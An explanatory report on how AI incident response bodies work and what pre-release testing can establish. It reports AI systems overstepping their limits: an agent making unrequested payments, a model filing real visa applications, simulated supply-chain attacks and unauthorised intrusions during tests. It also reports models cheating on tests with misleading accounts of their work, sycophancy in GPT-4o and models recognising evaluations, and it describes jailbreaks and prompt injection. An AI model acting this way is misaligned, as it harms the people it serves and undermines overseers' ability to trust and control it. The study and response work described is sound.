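# AI incident response bodies and how they work alongside testing before release

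## AI incidents, response teams and testing bodies

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use, failure or compromise of an AI system causes harm or breaches the system's security. AI incident response bodies take in reports of incidents, limit the damage, get flaws repaired, warn others who may be at risk and look for the cause. They may be based in universities, governments or the companies that build AI. Other organisations test AI models before release, and testers and responders need each other's findings.

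An invented case gives an idea of the work. A furniture importer uses an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line) to match invoices against deliveries. One Friday evening the agent begins to pay the invoices as well, which nobody told it to do. By Monday it has sent 31 payments, a few of them to suppliers that the importer dropped years ago. Several questions come up at once:

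- Who notices? It might be the bank, the bookkeeper on Monday morning, or a supplier puzzled by the money.
- Who stops it? The importer can cut the agent off from the bank account. Only the company that sells the agent can change how it behaves for everyone.
- Who else is exposed? Other firms may be running the same agent, or different agents built on the same underlying model.
- Who must be told? The bank and the suppliers, certainly, and perhaps the developer or a regulator.
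- Who finds the cause? The importer holds the payment records, while the developer understands the model and may hold the logs of what the agent did.

Neither the importer, the developer nor the bank can answer all of these questions alone. Much of incident response is getting people who each know part of what happened to talk to one another quickly.

### What counts as an incident

Who takes charge of an AI incident depends partly on the type of incident. The US government's AI Action Plan gave NIST, the national standards agency, the job of adding AI to the standards and practices of incident response teams. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management* (2026).

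One type of AI incident is "AI under attack", in which somebody compromises the security of an AI system, for instance by stealing a model, corrupting the data it learns from, or using prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the system will read). The working definition comes from a playbook by a US government and industry partnership and follows the usual pattern in computer security. It covers an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information "without lawful authority".

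The other category, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm that an AI system causes when nobody has broken its security. Examples include a criminal getting a model's help to make a biological weapon, a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, and a failure in a system that helps run critical infrastructure. Raunak and Cihon noted that officials might limit the category to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety.

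NIST's proposal classifies incidents by whether the AI system suffers the harm or causes it, with little regard to malice. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, presented an older scheme at NIST that sorted incidents into intentional ones, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as user error. Under that scheme, the would-be bioweapon maker looks like an attacker. NIST's proposal groups that case with the malfunctioning chatbot, because in both cases the danger to the public comes from the model itself and no one has broken into it.

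Some events don't fit neatly into either scheme. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Nelson pointed out that attackers can also use AI to deceive people, by writing more convincing phishing messages, and that this falls outside the working definition of an attack on AI. AI can also increase an attacker's capacity by carrying out a campaign on its own. The victim of such a campaign may not use AI, and Nelson left open what guidance the victim's response team would need.

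The importer's runaway agent reveals a different gap. It had a valid login and permission to work in the accounts, so nobody broke in. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed comments that companies and others sent to NIST on agent security, and reports that both Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The complaint is fair, but the gap is perhaps narrower than it sounds, because the federal definition also covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. A determined lawyer could argue that the payments were such violations. Still, the drafters were thinking of people who break rules, and the definition gives responders little guidance on handling software that breaks them.

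In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST's AI centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. This voluntary guidance is built around ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US administration's term for all AI since September 2026. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator set either to define the task or to keep it under human oversight.

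This definition depends on whether an agent exceeded its limits, regardless of harm. An event can qualify even if it affects no one outside the organisation, and it can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use. It need not involve hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples, so the events at the importer that weekend would count if the agent was only permitted to match invoices.

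*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows why harm would have been a poor threshold for reporting incidents. Anthropic asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website. Between May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. There would be little to report if harm were the threshold, but anyone running such agents would want to know that one had left its practice environment and entered a live government process.

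"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to act, so a hijacked agent falls outside the definition. If one of the importer's invoices had carried hidden text ordering the agent to pay a certain account, the agent would have been following a criminal's instruction, and the agencies would not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They say the same of a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor. They distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone directing it to.

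Distinguishing an attack from an agent's own misbehaviour helps with prevention, because the two call for different defences. It helps much less in the first hour of an incident. The bookkeeper sees the same 31 payments either way, and responders can find out whether somebody planted an instruction only by examining what the agent read and did. They therefore have to start work before they know which kind of incident they have.

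The same guidance defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a human approval step had held back the agent's draft payments, the importer would have lost nothing and still learned something about the agent. Hoefer argues for collecting near-misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once.

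### The Morris worm and the first CERT

Computer security got its emergency response teams after a worm spread across the internet on the night of 2 November 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. This one is named after its author, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. The internet was then a research network of about 60,000 computers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reconstructed the episode in *Computer Security* (1989). The first reports came at nine in the evening, Eastern time, and by early morning the worm had reached thousands of machines. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so many times that it clogged the computers it entered.

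People who spotted the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but also stopped them from receiving news of the repair. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about fixes and had no specialist on site to judge which to follow. No organisation was responsible for counting the infected computers. The press reported 6,000, a figure that reportedly came from extrapolating one university's estimate of its own losses to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated between 1,000 and 3,000.

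The technical work went fast. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, posted repairs for the flaws by late on 3 November, and by the following evening most sites were clean. University experts did most of this work, and government staff played a small part. Almost a month later, though, some sites had still not reconnected. The network had lacked a place to send reports and get trustworthy answers.

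William Scherlis and Stephen Squires proposed a response team in a confidential memo to the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency that had created the internet's forerunner. According to Communications of the ACM, they wanted the team on duty around the clock. The Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, started on 14 November at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, with a core of five people and a list of more than 100 specialists to call on. DARPA asked it to coordinate the response to emergencies, handle information about flaws and fixes, and promote precautions, but gave it no authority. GAO reported that CERT could only make recommendations, and that its officials knew they would have to earn credibility to get anyone to listen.

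DARPA meant CERT as a prototype, and others soon copied it. The Department of Energy started work on its own centre in February 1989, and the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) listed several emergency teams offering a 24-hour service. CERT has since expanded into many other areas of security, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *The CERT Division*. In November 2023 the institute announced the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT).

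### What a response team does

Such a group is now generally called a computer security incident response team, or CSIRT; "CERT" is an older name. The standard description of their work is the *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019), from the teams' international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). A CSIRT helps its constituency, the defined set of organisations or people it serves, to prevent, detect, handle and respond to security incidents. The constituency may be a single company, a research network or a whole country. A product security team instead looks after what a company sells, whoever the customers are. The importer might thus deal with both its country's CSIRT and the agent vendor's product team over the same 31 payments.

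FIRST groups the services into five areas and does not expect any team to offer all of them. One area, event management, involves watching logs and alerts for signs of trouble and sorting real incidents from false alarms. In bigger organisations, a separate operations centre often does this.

Incident management is the work most people associate with a response team. Staff accept a report, judge whether it describes a real incident, decide how urgent it is, analyse what happened, help the victim contain the damage and recover, and coordinate everyone else involved. FIRST notes that a team coordinating many organisations seldom knows their systems in detail, so the affected organisation is often better placed to find the root cause.

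Vulnerability management deals with flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them yet. A team may receive a report of a flaw, confirm it, bring together the companies whose products contain it, and publish a warning, but it rarely installs the fix itself. Coordination matters most when several products share a flaw, which is common in AI because many companies build on the same few models.

Situational awareness is a response body's current picture of incidents, threats and weaknesses across its constituency. The importer sees the payments as an isolated incident, but a team that hears from nine other firms with the same agent can see a pattern and warn another firm before its agent does the same. Knowledge transfer, the remaining area, means passing on what the team has learned, using training, advice and emergency drills.

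FIRST drew up this version of the framework in 2019 with computers and networks in mind, and its method for sorting reports is dated. Teams ask whether an event has damaged, or could damage, the confidentiality, availability, integrity or authenticity of information or other assets. A CSIRT that applied this test strictly might class the importer's case as an accounting dispute rather than a security incident, and close it.

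Responding to an incident is different from reporting it to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes reporting as a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, within a set time after the event. Response happens in real time and aims to contain and repair the damage. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions so that others can learn. The forum warned governments not to assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. Its members would be subject to such duties and have an interest in keeping them light, but the point holds, because notifying a regulator does not itself contain or repair the damage.

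### What a testing body does

A testing body examines an AI model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, usually before release. The AI Security Institute does this for the British government. In the United States the work falls to NIST's AI centre, which NIST (2026) described in January as facilitating "testing and collaborative research" on commercial AI systems. An evaluation has a start and an end, whereas a response team has to be reachable whenever something breaks. Testers choose the tasks, stage the attacks and can repeat a trial that gave an odd result, but they learn only about the situations they thought to try. Responders have to work from one unplanned event in a real setting, with whatever logs survive. Testers have the most influence before release, when a developer can still change the model or hold it back, but they generally need the developer's cooperation to get access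 and may have no right to block anything. A company's own response team can often disconnect a system at once, while an outside coordinator may have no more formal authority than CERT had in 1988.

Testing and incident response overlap. The model that filed the visa applications did so during a test, and the October guidance covers training and evaluation because agents can do damage in either stage. If this happens in a test, the people running it are the first responders, whether or not they have prepared for it.

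## What testing before release can and cannot establish

Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. But models that did well in testing still cause incidents, and some of the reasons for this would remain even if the tests were much better.

### What testers measure

Much of the testing before release is for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a chemical weapon or break into a network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, no relation to Carnegie Mellon's AISIRT) described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). The least laborious is a large set of questions, where another AI model marks the answers against experts' criteria. To test agents, AISI hides a piece of text called a flag in a target computer system and checks whether the agent can reach it. Specialists also probe the model by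 hand, and in the most laborious studies AISI compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. Quick automated tests take a week or two, including the report. A worrying result leads to slower tests, which can last several weeks, and there may be little time for them before the release date.

A test score can understate or overstate what a model can do. It depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. In mid-2026 AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured ability, and in July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber ability.

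Testers assess a model's safeguards by trying to get past them and timing how long it takes. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, and several hours in a later one. That is a big improvement, but the testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested in some way.

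Neither kind of test shows what a model will do unprompted. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it cybersecurity tasks to see whether it would attack targets outside them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Other AI models simulated the whole setting, so nothing reached a real computer. AISI also had the model's cyber safeguards switched off to see what the model would attempt. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor forecast of what the released product will do.

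Turning such results into a decision takes a good deal of judgement. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published account of its testing) that the model had become too capable for many of the company's objectively scored tests. Anthropic therefore relied on trends and its own staff's impressions.

Outside testers have their own constraints. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates models, used ordinary access to Claude Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic to assess whether the model could speed up AI research. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate such research, but said it was uncertain. It let Anthropic review and edit the summary before signing it off. Sometimes outside testing does not happen at all. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic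 kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release tests. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

### Rare failures

Suppose that a model fails at some type of task with probability *p* each time. It gets through one run cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large *p* could be before their clean record becomes an implausible stroke of luck. By convention, implausible means a chance below 5%, so they solve

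(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a run of *n* independent tests with no failures. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, more than 95% of such runs would have included at least one failure. A clean record is therefore good evidence against any rate above 3/*n*, but it cannot rule out lower rates.

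After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers give the model 10 million comparable tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be far smaller, or zero, but testers cannot tell which from these results. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million clean runs, which is three days of the model's entire workload.

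Even this bound depends on generous assumptions, including that the runs are independent. If testers reach 3,000 runs by repeating 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the model responds in much the same way each time a scenario is repeated, they have only about 100 independent observations and a bound of 3%. Testing by hand gives an even weaker bound. AISI says that its experts usually try each scenario only once, and a single run without a failure is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%.

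The test tasks must also resemble the real ones. Testers often pick unusually harsh cases, which could make the everyday failure rate lower than the bound suggests, but they may also miss the rare situation in which the model fails. Someone also has to notice each failure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), who writes on the forum LessWrong, describes nearly missing some while checking runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's account of its work sounded so honest, but then found that the numbers in that account did not match those in the model's code.

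### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. That is doubtful if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. When AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

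Models are also fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that worked out, from inside a closed-off test system, the name of the organisation running it and the identity of a human operator.

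It is much less clear how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. A model might behave better because it may be under observation, or worse because it treats the consequences as unreal. When peralice added a line to a task stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

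Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. In one episode, however, a model reasoned that it was probably being tested and that refusing might be the right answer, then carried out the dangerous instruction. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.

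A model's remarks about being tested are an incomplete guide to whether it recognizes a test. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words. The company later examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings and judged that awareness of a test had shaped at least one concrete choice in 43% of its audit records, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gave little idea of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse. The complaint is reasonable, because nobody can correct a test score for the effect without knowing its direction.

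At least one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether the model reliably acts as people intend) because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Altering the model's internal signals during a test may help. Hua and colleagues, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted those signals so that it acted as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which METR, for example, did not have for Mythos 5.2.

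### Changes after testing

Suppose the developer had thoroughly tested the model behind the importer's invoice agent. The agent's vendor then added instructions and tools, and the importer gave the agent a login to the accounts. Nobody had tested that combination, and the developer probably did not know it existed.

AISI's *Early lessons* lists changes that should prompt a new test after release, such as adding a web search tool, training the model further for a specialised field, or letting it take in longer documents. A model that passed its tests may also be able to do more a few months later without any action by its developer, because an outsider has published a better framework for running agents or a new way to get round safeguards.

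In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testers concentrate too much on the model and too little on the systems and people around it. They want testing to run from the first idea for a product to its retirement. They accept that no amount of testing before release will anticipate every problem, and that somebody must keep monitoring the product afterwards. Testing this broadly would be expensive, and a developer cannot reproduce every customer's set-up, but it could at least test its agent with the permissions that customers are likely to grant.

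### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It tested the new version before release but missed that the update had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company missed the problem.

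The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

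OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, especially those on behaviour. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

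The doubts came from people who had talked to the model. OpenAI has experienced staff do this before every launch and informally calls it a "vibe check". Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice was probably harder than it looks in hindsight, since people who try out every new model must have vague doubts about many of them.

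The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and users' feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

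The rule of three would not have helped here, because sycophancy was common enough to show up within a weekend. A million more runs of the same evaluations would only have made OpenAI more confident. The A/B test may have made things worse, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback in training, and the A/B test that OpenAI relied on to catch the problem had the same weakness.

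OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI announced them after it had released the update to a service with 500 million weekly users.

### Models at work before release

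Tests timed for a model's public release come too late to prevent harm from its earlier use inside the company. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026, well over a month before it published the system card. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before internal use, to make sure that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, but a day is a short time to judge this. Anthropic later reported oversights, discovered late in the full evaluation, that had put the company at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on monitoring its written reasoning.

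The tests can themselves cause incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same outside partner built all of these tests, and a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. OpenAI has had an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and AISI had one in its own cyber tests in July (AISI, 2026).

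Anthropic found three of its four cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. If each case counts as one failure, the rate is roughly 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would show no failures about 94% of the time. But this rate is an average, and the risk was presumably much higher in one partner's faulty set-up, where all the cases occurred, than elsewhere.

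### Harms that nobody can undo

For some harms, testing less and relying on a fast response would be a serious mistake, even though problems can get past testers in many ways.

Responders do best with damage that grows over time or is reversible. The importer can ask its suppliers to return the money, and OpenAI could bring back the old GPT-4o in about a day. But if a model gives someone the missing steps for a biological weapon, responders can close that person's account and stop the model from giving the steps to anyone else, but they cannot take back what the person has learned. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, after publishing them, because anyone may have copied them. A response to harms like these can at best prevent the next case, so preventing the first depends on what the developer learns and does before release.

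Testing is good at showing that a model has an ability, because one success is enough to prove it. Even three thousand failed attempts to get a working cyberattack out of a model leave room for doubt, since the testers may not have pushed hard enough or the model may have held back. A worrying result therefore deserves much more weight than a reassuring one.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a test result changing a release. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because attackers could use that ability to break in and defenders could use it to repair flaws, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Its safety policy did not require this restriction, so a less cautious company with the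 same policy and test results could have sold the model to everyone.

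## The kinds of body that respond to AI incidents

At least five kinds of organisation deal with the failures that testers miss: coordination centres at research institutions, national cybersecurity agencies, government AI institutes, regulators, and developers' own teams. They differ in whom they serve, what they can order people to do, and how much of a model and its logs they can see. None of them was designed to handle a runaway invoice agent. Even after contacting all five, the importer might have to resolve much of the problem itself.

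### The coordination centre: AISIRT

AISIRT grew out of the original CERT, now the CERT Coordination Center. By 2023, some of the reports CERT received concerned AI. Greg Touhill, director of the Software Engineering Institute's CERT division, described them in a Federal News Network interview, *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. People had reported attacks through the data supply chain, attacks on algorithms, and scans by outsiders trying to work out which models and frameworks a system used.

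In the summer of 2023, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute decided that AI urgently needed its own incident response team. The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) was partly operational in August and fully operational in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) announced it on 28 November. The founding statement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, gave a further reason for the team, which was to help develop the new security response capabilities that President Biden's executive order on AI had called for a month earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the team continued.

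Its sponsors are in the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which probably affects its priorities. At its founding, it promised attention to "all sorts of AI systems", from shopping and lifestyle platforms to critical infrastructure, and Touhill said that reports came from government, industry and consumers. But Infosecurity Magazine describes a focus on systems that defence and national security organisations use or care about. The importer can report its agent, but the report may not get priority.

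AISIRT has four parts: an incident response element, tools for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems, a framework for managing them, and a situational awareness service. It is organized like a traditional CSIRT. A team lead explains the technical findings to the people affected, and the other members include system administrators, network engineers, AI specialists and threat researchers. The team calls in experts from the university or trusted partners when a case requires them. Like the original CERT, it works by advice and persuasion. It cannot make a company hand over a model, keep its logs or repair a flaw.

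The team looks for ordinary software flaws, for ways to fool or corrupt a machine-learning model, and for flaws that let an attacker combine the two. The Software Engineering Institute's podcast *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024) likewise describes the team's purpose as protection against adversaries. A runaway agent with a valid login does not fit that purpose well. In practice, the team also handles problems that are not attacks, because it often cannot tell whether a problem is one. Touhill said that the scale of AI systems and the number of programming languages in them made it extremely difficult to tell an attack from a defect. Some reported problems turned out to be "self-inflicted wounds", where companies had skipped good engineering practice in a race to market.

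Touhill did not say how many cases the team has handled, but said that all the AI reports were under embargo so that the team could work privately with whoever had sent them in. Companies might not report at all without the embargo, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how well the team does its job. The only figure Touhill gave was for the network around the team, in which CERT shares information with more than 3,900 companies.

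At the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security gathering, Touhill and Lauren McIlvenny, the institute's technical director of threat analysis, described what they had learned. Their first lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They thought that cybersecurity processes were mature and should be the starting point for AI. They had found vulnerabilities throughout AI systems, well beyond the model. They also reported that the complexity of these systems made it harder to diagnose faults and to sort urgent cases from minor ones. The tools for finding vulnerabilities did not exist yet, they said, and AI developers needed training in secure development. Deliberately attacking a system during development could reveal serious weaknesses.

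AI incidents can be hard to diagnose. A system may run across several clouds operated by different companies, and if the model learns as its data changes, Touhill said in an interview, investigators can never get back to the exact moment when the problem occurred. That overstates the difficulty for most chatbots, whose weights stay fixed between updates, but their problems can still be hard to reproduce because the same request can produce a different answer the second time.

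The speakers acknowledged that these lessons came from little more than six months of work. McIlvenny expected that at least a fifth of AISIRT's structure would have to change. They also had unanswered questions, such as what standard of care the law would require of a company that uses AI, and what a company should do if its secrets leak into a generative AI system.

By mid-2026 AISIRT had a new source of cases in FLARE-AI, which Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes as an open-source website where anyone can report an AI flaw and choose who receives the report. Reports sent to the Software Engineering Institute arrive in VINCE, the platform CERT already uses for software flaws, and staff from CERT and AISIRT review them. If the staff think it is warranted, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies, and they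 can give the flaw a CVE identifier, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability. McIlvenny argues for a central team because people who spot a problem in one model are not checking whether every other vendor's product has the same weakness.

### National cybersecurity agencies

A national cybersecurity agency does similar work for a whole country, with government backing. The American agency, CISA, dates from 2018 and helps protect federal systems and critical infrastructure such as the power grid. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw by a set date, but it mostly has to persuade private companies.

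For such an agency, AI is a new cause of a familiar kind of incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's network. The agency's staff know how to restore the network and which other water companies to warn. But they probably have no access to the model or its developer's logs, and they may not realise for some time that an AI agent was involved. The furniture importer would get less help from them, because its network is working properly and its business would not count as critical infrastructure.

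### AI institutes

A government AI institute has nearly the opposite strengths. The staff of Britain's AISI know the most advanced models well, often before the public has heard of them, and could help find out whether a model is prone to the behaviour that caused an incident. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in its tests before release and has drawn top technical staff into government on less than private-sector pay. But they add that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that its access depends on goodwill and has been under threat. A developer may be less willing than usual to give access just after an embarrassing incident.

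An institute that tests models also lacks ties to many of the organizations it would need to help after an incident. It works with a few developers, but the victims may be thousands of firms that have never heard of the institute.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has moved towards incident response by giving advice. It had already published guides to testing, and in January 2026 it published the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). The institute reasons that nobody can prevent every failure, so organisations that use AI must be able to limit the damage. It proposes to judge their readiness by observability (how well they can follow what an AI system is doing and why) and controllability (their ability to halt or change it). A company that can stop its AI but cannot follow what it is doing will tend to shut down far more than it needs to.

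One of the institute's invented scenarios resembles the importer's case. Hidden instructions in an outside report lead a company's AI agent to ship goods from a warehouse at night without authority. One supplier blames unexpected commands, another reports that everything was working normally, and nobody finds the cause. The managers go back to manual work. In a second version, a shared monitoring system blocks the abnormal commands and the warehouse stays open. Since the institute wrote both endings, they are not evidence that such a system would work, but the dispute between suppliers is plausible. The institute concludes that responses need mechanisms that cross organisational boundaries. It describes what these might look like and presents the book as a catalyst for others to act on, but does not offer to respond to incidents itself.

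### Regulators

Regulators can give orders. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows the Commission to demand documents from these developers and to evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. Neither AISIRT nor Britain's AISI has comparable powers.

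Legal power makes confidentiality harder. A company that expects a fine will want its lawyers to read an incident report first. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares China's rules with Europe's and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to ease this fear. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more candid, although the regulator can still find wrongdoing later by other means.

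Ordering a developer to withdraw a model is also a blunt response to an incident that is still unfolding. The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, but *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how two of the country's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. If a regulator had a model withdrawn over the importer's 31 payments, every other customer of that model would lose it too. For most incidents, a regulator is more useful afterwards, when somebody has to establish whether the developer did what it promised.

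### Developers' own teams

The developer's own team can usually do the most, and do it soonest, because it controls the product and may hold the logs. OpenAI, for example, needed nobody's permission to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. A developer can also pay specialists far more than a government can. But if another organization runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no logs of what happened and cannot shut the model down.

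The larger worry is that the team answers to a company that may prefer customers not to hear about a fault, and it decides for itself which problems count. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI and found that 36% gave outsiders no channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, and few accepted reports of jailbreaks. These figures describe written policies, and a company without a reporting page may still act on an email sent to the right person, but an outsider has to know where to send it.

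The table shows how the work of an incident divides among the five.

| | Taking in reports | Stopping the damage | Getting flaws repaired | Warning others | Finding the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination centre** (AISIRT) | From anyone, in confidence | Gives advice | Brings the affected companies together | Publishes notes on flaws | Helps, with whatever evidence companies share |
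| **National cyber agency** (CISA) | From government and infrastructure operators | Helps victims; can give orders to federal agencies | Presses for repairs | Alerts whole industries | Sees the victim's network, seldom the model |
| **AI institute** (UK AISI) | Mainly through its own tests | No power to do so | Tells developers what it has found | Publishes research | Can test the model if the developer agrees |
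| **Regulator** (EU AI Office) | From developers, by law | Can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | Can require changes | Depends on what it may disclose | Can demand documents and access |
| **Developer's own team** | From users, researchers and its own monitoring | Can change or switch off what it hosts | Repairs its own model | Tells its customers | Has the best evidence and a stake in the answer |

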